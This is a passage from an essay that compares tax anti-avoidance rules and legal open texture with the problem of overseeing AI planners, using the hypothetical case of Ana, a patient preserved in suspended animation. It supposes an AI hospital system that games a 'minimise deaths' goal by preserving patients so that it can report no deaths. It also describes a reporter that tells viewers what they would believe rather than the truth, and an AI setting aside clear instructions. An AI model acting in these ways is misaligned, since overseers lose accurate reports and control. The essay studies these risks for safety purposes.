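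Tax lawyers and AI researchers do not seem to have drawn this parallel, but it suggests a test for planners. Developers could count every unclear case as a failure and run the search again. If the planner chose the same plan, its success would not depend on a generous reading of a word. If it chose a different one, a person should examine the first plan before anyone carries it out. The test would still miss any unclear case the reporter failed to recognise.

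Polito (2014) argues that Hand, in *Helvering v. Gregory*, upset a careful legislative compromise to reach the result his court preferred. Easterbrook worried that judges who extend statutes do the same. An AI system that reasoned like Hand might likewise set aside a clear instruction because it misunderstood the instruction's purpose. It would be safer to let a system use this reasoning to reject its own plans than to escape its instructions.

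### Rules against avoidance

Many countries have put a similar principle into their tax statutes. A general anti-avoidance rule lets the tax authority deny a benefit when a transaction satisfies the words of the law but has no substantial purpose except to obtain that benefit. Under Australia's version, courts decide whether the benefit was the dominant purpose of the scheme. They consider eight factors and decide how much each one counts, according to *The world according to GAAR* (2012), a study of 95 cases. The study also notes that critics think the test leaves taxpayers too uncertain.

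Britain adopted its general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) for tax in 2013. It applies to schemes that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and an independent body, the GAAR Advisory Panel, gives opinions on particular schemes. In January 2026 the panel found against people who had bought shares in a company and given them to an employee trust to avoid inheritance tax (GAAR Advisory Panel 2026). In July it reached the same conclusion about a scheme that used dual payments to disguise people's pay. Each opinion helps others to recognise similar schemes, much as a precedent would.

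The evidence on how well these rules work is mixed. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, studied what happened to companies' taxes when countries introduced or strengthened such a rule. Tax avoidance fell significantly, especially among companies that had avoided the most tax before. The effect was also stronger in countries where the taxpayer has the burden of proof.

Legal scholars are less enthusiastic. Kujinga found that general anti-avoidance rules had limited success in South Africa, Canada and Australia, and listed uncertainty, the role of judges and aggressive taxpayers among the reasons. A witness told Canada's parliament that the Canadian rule was "notoriously difficult to apply" (openparliament.ca). Canada added a penalty and a test of economic substance in 2024, but the witness thought it was too early to know whether these would change how courts decide.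 In *GAAR in Action* (2020), Hwong and Li found modest statistical support for the view that judges are not well placed to identify avoidance in which a taxpayer replaces a taxed transaction with a close substitute.

These findings are compatible, because a company may abandon a scheme for fear of a rule that the authorities would struggle to enforce in court. The risk of losing would deter an AI planner only if its designers made risky plans score worse. The result about the burden of proof may be more useful to designers. If it holds for AI systems, the burden should be on whoever wants to carry out an unfamiliar plan to show that it preserves what people care about.

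Tax authorities and judges can understand a tax scheme once they have found it, an advantage that overseers of a superhuman planner would lack. Even with this advantage, they have trouble deciding which schemes to reject.

### Correcting mistakes

When a court extends a word badly, a higher court can reverse the decision or the legislature can change the law. Other courts may also refuse to follow the decision, as many did after *Riggs*. An AI system, however, may act on its reading of a word before anyone can object, and some actions cannot be undone.

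Courts also face irreversible consequences, and they often deal with them by keeping things as they are until they have decided. A judge can postpone an execution or order a builder to stop work. The Supreme Court's ruling for the snail darter halted a nearly finished dam. Congress later let the dam open, but nobody could have brought back an extinct fish. We could hold a planner to the same caution, and Christiano and colleagues want people to judge plans partly by whether the plans keep future options open.

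However, people can correct a mistake only if they can still recognise it. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, a small change in the composition of the air causes no immediate harm but slowly damages people's reasoning. By the time the effects are large, the people who ought to object have been breathing that air for years, so any appeal would be heard by people whose own reasoning is damaged. Christiano and colleagues suggest keeping people, where possible, in conditions similar to those they are adapted to, which does not require anyone to know exactly how a new atmosphere would affect the mind.

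Courts also work slowly. New York's judges took 64 years to get from the belladonna case to the Buick case, which gave them time to see the effects of each decision. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* acknowledges that nobody designed existing laws for small decisions by billions of AI agents. If these agents made a billion decisions a day and one in a million was unclear, people would face 1,000 hard cases a day, while the United States Supreme Court hears about 60 cases a year.

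That comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because many of the 1,000 would raise the same question. If they fell into 20 kinds, people would need to make only 20 rulings. The delay before a ruling spreads is harder to replace. When one state's court adopts a bad rule, other states can watch the results before deciding whether to follow it, but a developer can send a new ruling to every copy of a model overnight. The developer could try the ruling on a few copies first, though this would reveal only harms that appear quickly and that people know how to recognise.

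*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* expresses cautious hope that legal methods could work even for superintelligent systems, partly because law has come to govern ever more complex bodies, such as multinational corporations and government bureaucracies. This is an encouraging sign that legal methods can scale, but a corporation consists of people, and a court can make them explain in ordinary language what they did.

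### Is Ana alive?

Suppose Ana is dying of an infection that no doctor can cure. An AI system offers to preserve her until there is a treatment, by stopping every chemical reaction in her body. Nobody else understands how the process works. Afterwards she has no heartbeat or brain activity, but her body does not decay. Her husband asks whether she is alive.

A model law from the early 1980s, which most American states have adopted in some form, treats people as dead if either their circulation and breathing or all the functions of their entire brain have irreversibly stopped. Ana's have certainly stopped, so whether the law treats her as dead depends on the word "irreversibly".

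Two familiar kinds of patient help show why that word matters. Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient until her heart stops and her brain shows no activity, then warm her half an hour later. Nobody thinks she died during the operation. A patient whose whole brain has permanently stopped working is legally dead, even if a ventilator keeps her heart beating. A judge comparing Ana with these two would probably care more about whether Ana's brain can work again than about her heartbeat.

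The judge would therefore need information that perhaps only the AI system's model contains. The table separates the questions that need facts from those that need a ruling.

| Question about Ana | What people need in order to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can her brain work again? | A fact from the system's model |
| Would she remember her husband? | A fact from the system's model |
| Has the process changed something that people have no word for? | A fact that nobody would know to ask about |
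| Can her children inherit her house now? | A ruling |
| Would destroying her body be murder? | A ruling, which could differ from the one about the house |
| Is she alive? | The facts about her brain, and a ruling if those do not settle it |

Suppose the system's predictor shows a video of Ana waking up ten years later and hugging her husband. A reporter that predicts what viewers would believe will answer that she has recovered, which may be false. Christiano and colleagues list ways such a video could mislead. For example, it could show machines built to look like people, or human bodies whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. A court could protect Ana's house and marriage by ruling that she is alive, but the ruling would not make her wake up.

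Open texture becomes the main difficulty when people know the facts and still disagree. For example, the system might be able to revive Ana only by replacing every nerve cell with a part made of another material. An honest reporter would say that she will walk, talk and remember her wedding, and that none of her original brain will remain. Some people would think Ana had survived, and others would think the system had made a copy of her. More information about the new parts may not settle this, just as more biology did not settle which woman was the mother in *Johnson v. Calvert*.

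Caputo's work supports building precedents for such situations. People would decide Ana's case and give their reasons, and AI systems would apply the decision to similar patients. Families would know what to expect, and the answer would be the same whichever company's system was treating the patient. Caputo also observes that values play a greater role when a new case differs in important ways from the old ones, so the precedents would be least useful for the strangest processes.

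A planner could also exploit a precedent in Ana's favour. If a hospital tells its system to minimise deaths, and preserved patients count as alive, the system might preserve everyone who is difficult to treat. The hospital would then report no deaths while its beds filled with people nobody intended to wake. As in *Gregory*, someone would have to ask whether each patient had been preserved because a cure was likely or because it improved the figures.

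One could instead conclude that AI systems should not extend "alive" at all, because they could bring in values without anyone noticing. This objection is strong when the system decides how to extend the word, but weaker when people decide and publish their reasons, because everyone can then see the values and dispute them. But a few rulings would leave most of the choice open. If every preserved patient so far had woken with her own brain, the precedents would not show whether the brain or the memories mattered, and a system that used them to decide whether patients with new brains were alive would be choosing between the two.

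Christiano and colleagues would rather leave unclear cases undecided and have the planner aim for futures in which people are clearly alive. This is good advice if Ana can get an ordinary treatment. If she can't, she is in the same position as the dog that needed surgery, and the planner would let her die.

People can help Ana without first agreeing on whether to call her alive. While she is still awake, she can choose whether to be preserved, and a legislature could create a separate legal status for preserved patients, with its own rules about marriage and property. But Ana needs to know her chances of waking and what she would be like afterwards, and she has only the reporter's word for both.
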